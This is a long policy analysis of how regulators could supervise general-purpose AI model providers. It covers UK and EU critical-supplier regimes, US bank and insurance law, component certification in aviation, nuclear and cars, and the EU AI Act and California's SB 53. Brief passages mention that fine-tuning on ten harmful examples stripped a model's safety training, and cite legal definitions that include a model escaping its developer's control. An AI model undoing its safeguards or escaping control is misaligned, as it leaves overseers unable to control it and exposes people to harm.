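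OpenAI and Anthropic differ because separate companies run the clouds that host their models. If a model is essential to one of a cloud company's systemic services, the rules require that company to take "reasonable steps" to make sure the model's developer cooperates and gives the regulators relevant information. This duty binds only the cloud company, so the developer can still refuse. It also doesn't apply when a bank rents the model directly from the developer, because no designated company is involved.

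### A service that is available and wrong

The FCA says the oversight covers only the resilience of suppliers' services. For cloud computing, resilience mostly means keeping the service running and protecting data from theft. A language model can stay available and secure while its answers get worse.

The regulators' rules reach further than this suggests, because they define disruption to include a partial loss of quality or a service "not performing as intended". The regulators give the example of many firms relying on one AI model from a critical third party, and warn that there could be widespread consequences across the financial system if the model stopped working as intended. On paper, a model that starts leaving out breached loan conditions therefore counts as a disruption.

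That definition would be much harder to apply to a real model. It is clear what a payment system should do with a payment, but the supplier of a general-purpose model never undertook to spot a breached condition on page 60. Without a specification, the supplier could reply that the model is performing as intended and that the bank chose an unsuitable use. The supplier must report an incident only if the disruption is serious or may seriously harm firms' data or other assets. It also sets its own maximum tolerable level of disruption, which must include at least one measure based on time but need not include any measure of quality.

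Suppose twenty banks use the same model and each writes 2,000 credit memos a year. If an update raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 3%, the banks will write about 400 more memos with serious errors each year, even with no downtime. An outage lasting a full working day would delay about 160 memos, but everyone would notice it within minutes, and most of the delayed memos would be finished by the end of the week. A limit based only on time would cover the outage but not the bad update.

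The regulators could fix much of this without a new law. They could expect a model provider to also set a limit on quality, such as the maximum share of important facts that the model may omit from an agreed set of long documents. Somebody would have to choose the documents and mark the results, which is unfamiliar work for people who examine data centres. Breeden says the Bank already works with the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, on financial risks from AI agents. The institute's staff could help design such a test, but would need bankers to tell them which omissions matter.

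### What a regulator gets that a bank cannot

Even an imperfect regime would give regulators information that no single bank can obtain. A bank gets only what its contract allows, but regulators can require a designated supplier to hand over documents. The supplier must also tell regulators, unprompted, anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to be told, including plans for a major change to a systemic service.

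Regulators can also see across firms, whereas a bank usually doesn't know how many of its competitors use the same model. The Bank of England says that a contract dividing responsibility between a supplier and its customer may be sensible for the two parties, but neither has a reason to consider what happens when the supplier fails many interconnected firms at once.

Direct access could also save a lot of work. If one bank needs 785 hours to mark a paired sample of memos after an update, twenty banks would need 15,700 hours to look for the same fault. A regulator could instead require the provider to compare the old and new versions on long documents once. Each bank would still have to test its own product, because its software may divide up files or instruct the model differently, but it would know from the provider's results what to look for.

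That benefit depends on the findings reaching the banks. The British regime is better designed for this than the FDA's master file system, in which the device maker can't read the files. A designated supplier must give its financial customers "sufficient and timely information" to manage the risks of using its systemic services. A provider that found its model unreliable near the end of long inputs would probably have to tell the banks as well as the regulators.

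Banks may treat designation as a mark of quality and check designated suppliers less. The regulators have tried to prevent this by repeating that designation is not authorisation and that firms remain responsible for their suppliers. Seeing a supplier on the Treasury's list may still reassure a busy procurement team.

### Europe's list of nineteen

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the three EU-level financial regulators jointly name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly. They named 19 in November 2025, according to Reuters's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* gave the same EU total after the UK made its first designations in July 2026. The 19 include cloud, telecoms, data and consulting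 companies, but no specialist model developer.

DORA has much the same purpose as the British regime. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* quotes the regulators' aim of promoting "sound management of ICT risk" (ICT is information and communications technology). One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes.

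A European recommendation is weaker than a British direction because the supplier may decline to follow it, provided it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, require the financial firms they oversee to suspend or stop using the service. If a bad model update caused the fault, British regulators could order the designated supplier to restore the old version, whereas European regulators could recommend restoring it and, if the supplier refused, make banks switch the tool off.

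### American examiners and the bank's suppliers

The US Bank Service Company Act is simpler because regulators don't have to designate a supplier first. When a bank hires another company to do clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar work, federal banking agencies may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within thirty days. Examiners can reach large technology companies, as the Federal Reserve did in 2019 when its examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

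Drafting credit memos looks a lot like clerical work, so an agency could reasonably argue that it can examine the company that supplies the memo assistant. It could also argue that it can examine the model provider behind that company, because the Act covers work a bank has others do for it "by contract or otherwise". The provider might well dispute this, since it has no contract with the bank and sells the same service to everyone.

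The American agencies can reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more easily than other regulators can, because all three are American companies with staff and records in the United States. But the agencies have fewer standards to examine them against. The Act lets them treat a supplier's work as the bank's own, but their model risk guidance doesn't cover generative AI even when the bank does the work itself, so examiners would have to rely on general standards of safety and soundness, with help from the OCC's new framework. Because the agencies can't visit every company that works for a bank, they concentrate on the larger suppliers.

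### Insurance and the hurricane modellers

American insurers are regulated mainly by the states. State insurance commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in 2024 set up a task force to develop a framework for overseeing outside suppliers of data and predictive models. Its proposals can bind a supplier only where a state turns them into law. Until then, regulators usually hold the insurer responsible. In its 2023 bulletin on AI, the NAIC expects insurers to manage the risks of systems they buy, and suggests contract terms that give insurers audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators.

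Florida shows that direct review of a supplier's model can work. Insurers there set hurricane premiums using computer models built by a few specialist companies. A state commission publishes standards for those models and sends experts to the companies' offices, where they can examine trade secrets without making them public. Insurers may then justify their rates with models the commission has accepted. The reviewers assess whether the model is sound, not just whether the software keeps running.

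The approach suits hurricane models because each has one purpose and reviewers can compare its results with the losses from past storms. A commission could review one financial use of a language model in a similar way, such as summarising claims files, if it had a good set of files with agreed answers. It couldn't accept the model for insurance in general, because it would have no comparable record for uses nobody has thought of yet.

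### Suppliers abroad

Most of the companies regulators might want to supervise are foreign. The British rules apply wherever a supplier runs the service, and don't require it to open a UK branch or subsidiary. The July list consisted of European companies within American groups, but in November the Treasury designated BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., which are themselves American. A head office in San Francisco would therefore not legally prevent the Treasury from designating a model provider.

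Under DORA, by contrast, a financial firm in the EU may use a critical supplier from outside the bloc only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated critical. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list of critical suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The people and records that matter may be at the parent company. Regulators can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. The US government could therefore block a visit to a model provider's offices in California, perhaps because it regards the model as a national security asset.

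British regulators can't enter an office in California with a British warrant either. But they can threaten to bar British banks from using a designated supplier's service, and they don't need a foreign government's help to carry out the threat. Much of the harm would fall on the banks, though, and a provider with customers all over the world might accept the lost business.

Suppliers would prefer one set of demands. After Bloomberg's designation, its European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key". British and EU authorities have signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The agreement should reduce duplication for companies on both lists, but it gives neither side power in the United States.

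### Would a leading model provider qualify today?

A company that rents its model directly to many British banks and insurers probably doesn't meet the UK test as the regulators apply it today, but it comes closer than the Treasury's list suggests.

Public evidence on concentration is incomplete because no published figure shows how many large firms depend on the same model. How a bank gets the model also matters, because the Act applies to companies that provide services to financial firms. A developer whose model reaches a bank only through a software vendor could argue that it serves the vendor rather than the bank. If a bank downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the developer may have no continuing service to interrupt.

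The case for direct supervision is weakest on how much damage a failure would do. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk. If a provider's service went down for a day, staff could write credit memos by hand and process claims later, whereas an outage at a payments company stops payments.

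Banks might find it harder to replace the model than this implies. A bank can connect its software to another provider in an afternoon, but it then has to test the new model. If every bank moved at once, the other providers might not have enough computing capacity for them all. The regulators treat this kind of shortage as a reason to designate a supplier.

The better argument for designating a provider now concerns confidence. Suppose ten large banks discovered that the same model had been leaving bad news out of their loan files for a year. No service would have stopped, but investors might reasonably wonder what those loans were worth. The Treasury could act on such a threat if it had evidence that banks were making large lending decisions based on model-written memos with little checking, but nothing published so far shows this.

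AI agents could change the answer quickly. If one model initiated payments at several large banks, an outage or a bad update would resemble a failure at a payments company, and the Treasury has already designated two payments companies. The Financial Policy Committee expects the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, and has asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

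The Treasury would be unwise to wait until banks' dependence on a supplier is obvious. It needs about six months to designate a supplier, which then has up to twelve months to map its services and write its plan for handling incidents. Banks could rely on the supplier for about eighteen months before regulators saw the map or the plan, longer than OpenAI kept text-davinci-003 on sale. Regulators can shorten the delay by asking the four designated cloud companies now which models British financial firms rent through them, and how many of those firms would find each model hard to replace.

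## How do aviation, nuclear and car safety rules handle bought-in components?

Airliner manufacturers buy their engines from other companies, and aviation regulators approve each engine design separately from the aircraft. Nuclear plants and carmakers also buy parts from other companies, but their rules leave more of the checking to the buyer. No medical or financial regulator separately approves general-purpose AI models. The older industries show what a supplier has to provide before others can safely build on its product.

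### An engine with its own certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that a manufacturer gets its design approved through type certification, and that a large airliner has to meet the standards in Part 25 of the federal aviation rules. The engine needs a separate type certificate under Part 33. The engine maker runs endurance tests, shows what happens when the engine sucks in birds or loses a fan blade, and writes instructions that set the limits for installing and operating it.

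The aircraft maker can rely on the engine's certificate, but it still has to show that the installation is safe. For example, it must show that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure in the engine installation will endanger the aircraft.

Smaller equipment, such as altimeters and satellite navigation receivers, can have its own approval under a technical standard order, which sets minimum performance for one type of article. The approval lets a company make the article, but installing it in a particular aircraft takes a separate approval. If the company changes the design so much that the FAA would need to investigate it almost from scratch, the company must give the article a new model designation and apply again.

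The FAA keeps its authority over these suppliers after approval. They must report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of identifying them, and the FAA can order every operator of an affected engine to inspect or repair it, whatever aircraft it is on. A regulator with similar power over model providers could have ordered the provider in the three-firm case to restore the old version.

The FAA would first need a standard for approving a general-purpose AI model. It can write one for an engine because every engine does the same job. It could also write one for a model that does a single task, but not one that covers everything customers might ask a general-purpose model to do.

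### Bought-in software on an aircraft

For aircraft software, the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept a standard called DO-178C. The amount of work needed to meet it depends on the software's assurance level. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes five levels, from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

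Commercial off-the-shelf software has to meet the same DO-178C objectives as software written for the aircraft. If the supplier's development records have gaps, the company seeking approval has to fill them, perhaps by working out the software's requirements from its behaviour and testing against those. A good service history can help if the software has stayed stable, run in similar conditions and had its errors recorded. Since 2004 the FAA has also let the developer of a reusable component, such as an operating system, present its evidence once and obtain an acceptance letter that later aircraft projects can cite.

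One of the standard's main checks does not work well for neural networks. At Level C and above, engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, to find any untested parts. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

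### What aviation authorities accept from AI

The FAA has nevertheless agreed on a way to approve a small neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a low-risk (Level D) function in which the pilot always makes the decision. It gave the FAA the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agreed method applies to several technical standard orders. Component approval can therefore work for a neural network, at least when it has one function and its maker can document the training data. The FAA's first approvals will also focus on models that do not change after deployment.

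EASA is cautious too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially exclude machine learning from Levels A and B, and will accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard, and their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first edition will also be limited, to non-adaptive, supervised models up to Level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft this autumn, with a target date of 31 December.

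General-purpose language models don't fit these limits. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, and providers usually refine them by rewarding good answers, a method called reinforcement learning that the committee has left for a later edition. The triage device would also be too dangerous to qualify. Telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home is about as serious as a failure that aviation regulators class as hazardous, which is one that could kill a small number of people on board. Software that could cause such a failure normally belongs at Level B.

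EASA has started to consider language models, but mostly in non-binding documents. Its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, offer technical guidance on making AI trustworthy, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper, which develops guidance ahead of formal rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the draft covers large language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones, but strictly limits how critical their function can be. In September, EASA was still reviewing comments on the November proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

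In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool of any kind may not need qualification, meaning a formal check of the tool itself, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A maintenance engineer could check a language model's summary against the aircraft manual, but a patient given triage advice by a model has nothing to check it against.

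American and European regulators also differ in ways that matter to anyone buying a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. A device maker can test a rented model but cannot inspect its development, so the FAA's approach is more practical for buyers. But the FAA also expects the training data to cover the full range of valid inputs, which nobody can define when patients can type anything.

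### Accepting an ordinary part in a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants normally buy safety-related parts from suppliers that follow a special nuclear quality programme. Many suppliers dropped these expensive programmes as orders for new plants dwindled. A plant can instead buy an ordinary part and put it through commercial-grade dedication, in which the buyer, or another company it hires, identifies the part's critical characteristics and verifies them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial-Grade Dedication* describes the aim as "reasonable assurance" that the part will perform its safety function.

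Suppose a plant wants to use an ordinary relay, an electrical switch, to start an emergency cooling pump. Hanford Vit Plant's *VCGD Course Review and Introduction*, training material from a US government nuclear waste project, sets out the main steps, which would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the relay exactly, including its manufacturer and part number.
2. Define the application: this pump, in this cabinet.
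3. Find out what the relay must do for safety, in what conditions, and how much margin its design has.
4. Consider how likely the relay is to fail and what would happen. The coil might burn out, or the contacts might not close.
5. Choose the critical characteristics, such as the voltage at which the relay closes, the current it can carry and its ability to work during an earthquake.
6. Decide how to verify each characteristic, what result counts as a pass and how many relays to sample.

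The buyer can verify the relays by testing or inspecting them, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the supplier make and check them, or using their performance record. In a 1989 letter, the NRC told plant operators that they could not rely on the performance record alone unless it drew on industry-wide data for the same characteristics and application, and an audit had confirmed that the supplier controlled changes to the part. A general-purpose model's record with millions of users would not meet that test, because most of them don't use it for triage and the provider keeps changing it.

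A buyer can sometimes dedicate a part even if the supplier withholds information about it. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, acknowledges that the part may be "essentially a 'black box'", in which case the buyer has to find information through research and reverse engineering. Whoever dedicates the part also becomes responsible for evaluating and reporting its defects.

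But testing has limits when the part contains software. In 1997 the NRC accepted guidance for digital equipment that adds a group of characteristics called dependability, which includes the quality of the supplier's development and its control over versions. To judge these, the buyer usually has to examine the supplier as well as the product. Since 2022 the NRC has let buyers use a certificate from an accredited outside certifier for some of this work.

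The NRC also excludes some parts from being treated as commercial-grade items. If inspectors can find a defect only by checking the part during manufacture, the plant can't verify every critical characteristic of the finished part, so it has to buy from a supplier with a nuclear quality programme.

### A car part built on assumptions

Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262 to manage dangerous faults in electrical and electronic systems. Normally a carmaker works out what could go wrong in the vehicle and passes safety requirements to its suppliers. But a chipmaker may design a processor years before anyone chooses it for a car. The standard lets the chipmaker design the processor for an assumed use, as a "safety element out of context".

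The chipmaker might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will restart the processor within ten milliseconds if it freezes. It designs and tests the processor on that basis, then lists its assumptions in a safety manual. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, says the manual also covers how the carmaker must integrate, configure and test the part. The carmaker has to check every assumption against its own design. If its restart circuit takes fifty milliseconds, the carmaker must change the car, have the part changed or show that the delay is safe.

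Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that many component makers were highly critical of this at first, because they often didn't know how customers would use their parts. Most have since organised their production to meet the standard and supply the extensive paperwork it requires. The effort was worthwhile because carmakers buy so many components.

ISO's specification PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in safety-related vehicle systems. Developers derive each component's safety requirements from what the vehicle has to do, which works best when the component has a defined job. A carmaker can avoid much of the difficulty of using a general-purpose model by keeping it out of driving functions. When Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, it said the chatbot would have no access to vehicle data.

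### Why these arrangements work

All three industries depend on knowing what a part should do, which version they have and how it tends to fail. Aviation and car companies can usually count on a supplier that wants their business, but nuclear plants often can't.

| | Certified engine | Dedicated nuclear part | Car part built on assumptions | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable specification | Yes | The buyer writes one for its own use | Yes, for the assumed use | Not for most uses |
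| Fixed version | The regulator controls changes | The buyer checks for changes | The supplier controls versions | Only with downloaded weights or, for a while, pinning |
| Known ways of failing | Mostly | Mostly, for simple parts | Mostly | Some, with no complete list |
| Supplier that wants the market | Yes | Often not | Yes | Device makers are a small market |

Commercial-grade dedication is the closest match for a general-purpose model because it doesn't depend on the supplier being enthusiastic. The buyer can do much of the work itself, but it has to know which characteristics matter.

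### Dedicating the triage model

Suppose the triage maker tries this with a downloaded model. It limits the application to adults who write in English and send no more than 3,000 words. Three critical characteristics might be:

| Critical characteristic | How to verify it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts on an alarming symptom at the end of a long message | Test 600 long messages, each with such a symptom in the last line | No misses |
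| Rewording a message doesn't make the advice dangerous | Write 200 emergency cases in ten different ways each | No version gets advice to stay at home |
| The model is the one the maker tested | Compare the file's checksum | Exact match |

The maker could run the first test without the provider's help, and it would very probably have caught the fault in the three-firm case if the new version missed at least one symptom in a hundred. The checksum works better than any check available for a relay, because every copy of the model's weights is identical. Two relays from the same box can differ slightly, so the nuclear plant has to test a sample of them.

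Sampling is harder for the triage maker, which has to test messages instead of parts. A relay in a cabinet faces a limited range of voltages and temperatures, but patients can describe chest pain in countless ways, and next year's patients may write differently from those who supplied the test messages. Even if the 600 messages are representative and the test produces no misses, it can only rule out a miss rate of about one in 200 or worse. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 messages without a miss.

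The maker also cannot know whether its list of critical characteristics is complete. Engineers can derive a relay's critical characteristics from how relays fail, but the first characteristic in the table is there only because the three-firm case exposed that fault. The model might pass all three tests and still confuse a patient's current symptoms with those of an old illness. Nobody can verify a critical characteristic they haven't thought of, so a model that decides on its own who needs an ambulance probably wouldn't qualify as a commercial-grade item by the NRC's standard.

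Dedication looks more feasible if the model does less. For example, it might only copy symptoms from the patient's message into a form, while a fixed medical protocol determines the advice. The maker could then check each entry on the form against the message. The maker would still need a fixed version of the model, because NRC inspectors treat a replacement as like-for-like only if it is identical to the original. Each update to a hosted model would therefore count as a new part.

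### Three assumptions about the triage device

The provider could instead follow the car industry's approach and state the conditions under which its model is suitable for triage. It might assume that:

1. patients are adults who write in English and send no more than 3,000 words;
2. a separate safeguard sends anyone with certain warning signs to the emergency department, whatever the model recommends;
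3. a clinician reviews the advice before the patient acts on it.

The triage maker can easily enforce the word limit and check the language fairly well, but it cannot be sure that the patient is an adult, because a worried parent may describe a child's symptoms as their own.

It can also build the safeguard, but simple rules will miss some unusual descriptions. A second language model might recognise more of them, but it could miss the same ones as the first model, and those are the cases where the patient needs the safeguard.

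The triage device violates the third assumption, because nobody reviews its advice. In a car project, the integrator would have to add a reviewer, choose another component or show that the missing review didn't matter. Some providers already set conditions like this. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred customers from using its services to give tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

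Such a policy gives the customer only half of what a carmaker gets from a chipmaker. The chipmaker states its assumptions and commits that, if they hold, the part will meet specified safety requirements, which it supports with analysis and test results. A model provider restricts what the customer may do, but doesn't promise that the model will notice chest tightness in the last line of a message. To make that promise, the provider would have to study the dangers of triage, and then do similar work for lending, insurance claims and every other serious use.

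A specialist company might be more willing. It could take a downloadable model, freeze the version, test it for triage and sell it to device makers with a safety manual. Outside companies do similar work when they dedicate parts for nuclear plants. Several device makers could share the cost of 30,000 test messages, and the specialist could tell all of them when it found a defect. It could not offer the same service for a hosted model unless the provider agreed to keep the version frozen.

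## What do laws aimed at model developers give sector regulators?

Chipmakers write safety manuals because carmakers won't buy a processor without one. A model provider has little commercial reason to do the same for a small device company, but a legislature can order it to. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to describe the model to firms that build on it, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce that duty. American states have passed narrower laws about catastrophic risks, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. Medical and financial regulators get little from any of these laws. The AI Act gives national authorities a way to obtain information about a model, but in the three-firm case this applies only to the triage device, and not before December 2027.

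### What a provider has to write down

The AI Act's duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Each provider keeps one set of documents that authorities can request and another for firms that plan to build the model into an AI system.

| Required content | For authorities | For firms building on the model |
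|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, release date | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Yes | Yes |
| Origin and selection of training data | Yes, in more detail | Yes |
| Training method and computing power | Yes | Not listed |
| Results of the provider's own tests | Yes | Not listed |
| Maximum length of input | Not listed | Yes |

The last two rows matter for the fault in the three-firm case. The triage maker would learn how long a message the model accepts, but not necessarily how well the model reads the end of one. The Act also requires, more broadly, that the documents give these firms a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A provider that knew about the fault would therefore have trouble explaining why it left it out, but would have nothing to disclose if it had never looked for the fault.

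The provider must keep both sets up to date, but the Act doesn't require it to warn customers before replacing a model. The provider can also protect its trade secrets.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds some practical detail. Providers that sign its transparency chapter promise to answer further questions from downstream firms, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. Meta declined to sign. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code binds only its signatories and that no official European technical standard for these models exists yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone.

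Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. This is awkward for device makers because downloaded weights give them the best control over the version but may come with the least information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

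The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tell the AI Office about serious incidents.

It is debatable whether the fault in the three-firm case would count as a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers effects on public health and society that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and one bad update reaching a triage app, a bank and an insurer fits that description fairly well. But the definition also ties the risk to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and omitting the last line of a message is a weakness rather than a capability. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, the code of practice's list of risks runs from major accidents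 and disruption of critical sectors to loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A provider using that list would probably test for help with nerve agents well before it tested for omitted loan conditions.

### Which of the three products is high-risk?

The Act's strictest rules for AI products apply to "high-risk" systems, and only one of the three firms clearly has one. The triage device is high-risk because it is medical software that a notified body has to check, and because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The Act also lists judging people's creditworthiness, but the bank's assistant writes memos about businesses. For insurance, it lists only pricing and risk assessment for life and health cover, and the insurer's tool handles claims. The bank and the insurer could therefore use a faulty model for decisions worth millions of euros without coming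 under the high-risk rules.

Article 25, which divides duties along the supply chain, helps the triage maker most. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The triage maker could use this to ask for notice of updates and access to the old version for comparison. But the Act doesn't set the terms of the agreement or oblige anyone to sell to a device maker. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which are voluntary.

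Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A company that posts a general-purpose model's weights online is therefore not exempt, although it's hard to see how it could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them.

Under the same article, a firm takes over responsibility for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that uses a general chatbot to assess whether people can repay a loan has to meet the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and the chatbot's original provider has to cooperate by supplying information and access. But the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in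 its standard terms.

### When does fine-tuning make a firm the model's provider?

A downstream firm can also become the provider of the model itself if it changes the model enough. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm whose modification uses more than that takes on the model provider's duties, but only for the modification.

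Almost no device maker or bank will reach that line. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a language model as

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Suppose the triage maker downloads a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the maker fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of medical conversations, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become the model's provider.

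This rule is convenient because a firm can usually tell whether it has crossed the threshold. If the firm doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines provide a fixed figure to use instead.

But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples. The triage maker could also make the model worse at interpreting long messages without coming near the threshold. The maker would still be responsible for the finished device, where most of the harm would occur. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells it to other firms is more troubling, because it may have no duty under the Act to document its changes.

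### Who enforces which part

The AI Office enforces the duties on model providers and has had its full powers to do so since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to fix a breach or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with a public body for evaluating AI, and in their data the AI Office is the only such body that can act on what it finds.

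National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems. For banks and insurers, this is normally their existing financial supervisor, if the system is directly connected with their financial services. For medical devices, it is the authority that enforces device law, and the notified body checks that the manufacturer complies with both device law and the high-risk rules. Firms therefore avoid an additional inspector, but a device authority cannot order the model provider to change the model.

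Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises an AI system as well as the model beneath it if the same company developed both. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, for example, the AI Office would oversee the tool too. Sector authorities remain in charge of their own fields because the exceptions include financial institutions and regulated products such as medical devices.

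The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as consumer credit scoring will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products such as medical devices will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The triage device might have to meet the earlier date because it falls into both groups. In December 2025, the Commission proposed applying most of these requirements to medical devices only through device law.

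### From a suspicious device to the AI Office

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and a national device authority has received several complaints about the triage app. In each case the patient mentioned the alarming symptom last. The authority suspects the model, and could proceed as follows:

1. It asks the triage maker for its technical file, which has to describe any pre-trained model from another company and how the maker used it.
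2. The maker asks the model provider what changed. If the provider has signed the code of practice, it should normally answer within 14 days.
3. If the authority still can't finish its investigation, despite making all appropriate efforts to get the information, it sends a reasoned request to the AI Office.
4. The AI Office obtains the information, if necessary by demanding it from the provider, and has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

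The FDA has no equivalent power. But steps 2 and 4 alone could take 44 days. If five patients a day received dangerous advice, as in the earlier illustration, about 220 would have received it by then. The authority can restrict the device under its own powers as soon as it sees a serious risk, without waiting for the information. That information matters more for deciding whether the device can safely return and whether other devices have the same problem.

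The AI Office also decides what is relevant, and it can pass on only what it or the provider has. If the provider never compared the two versions on long messages, the authority will receive a thorough description of the training data but no explanation of the fault. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but only to check whether the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. A device authority has no right to order such an evaluation. The authority must also keep what it learns confidential, so the triage maker may never see it.

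A bank supervisor investigating the credit-memo assistant would fail at step 2, because the formal request is available only for investigations of high-risk systems and the assistant isn't one. National authorities can also ask for the provider's documentation, but under the code of practice those requests go through the AI Office and must be strictly necessary for the authority's work under the AI Act. A supervisor worried about the quality of business loans is working under banking law instead. It could question the bank or, to the extent that DORA allows, the bank's technology suppliers. It could also ask the AI Office for help informally, but the office would have no duty to provide it.

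The bank's software vendor has a stronger claim to the downstream documents than the supervisor does. Because the vendor builds the model into an AI system, it is entitled to them whether or not the system is high-risk, and it can complain to the AI Office if the model provider withholds them. The bank itself may have no such right if it only uses the finished product.

### California and New York

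The American laws address much larger disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. All of these developers must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send summaries of some risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

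SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a model sent 60 people with heart attacks home over the course of a year, the harm would not meet that definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June left out the words "single incident". Without them, harm that built up over many incidents would have been easier to count, although a triage error might still have failed the definition's other conditions.

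SB 53 gives sector regulators two somewhat useful sources of information. The state may forward incident reports to "appropriate state agencies" and the federal government, so California's insurance department or the FDA could receive one, but neither can demand it. The developer's public report on a new model must also state the model's intended uses, though most developers will presumably keep the description general to avoid expressing a medical intent.

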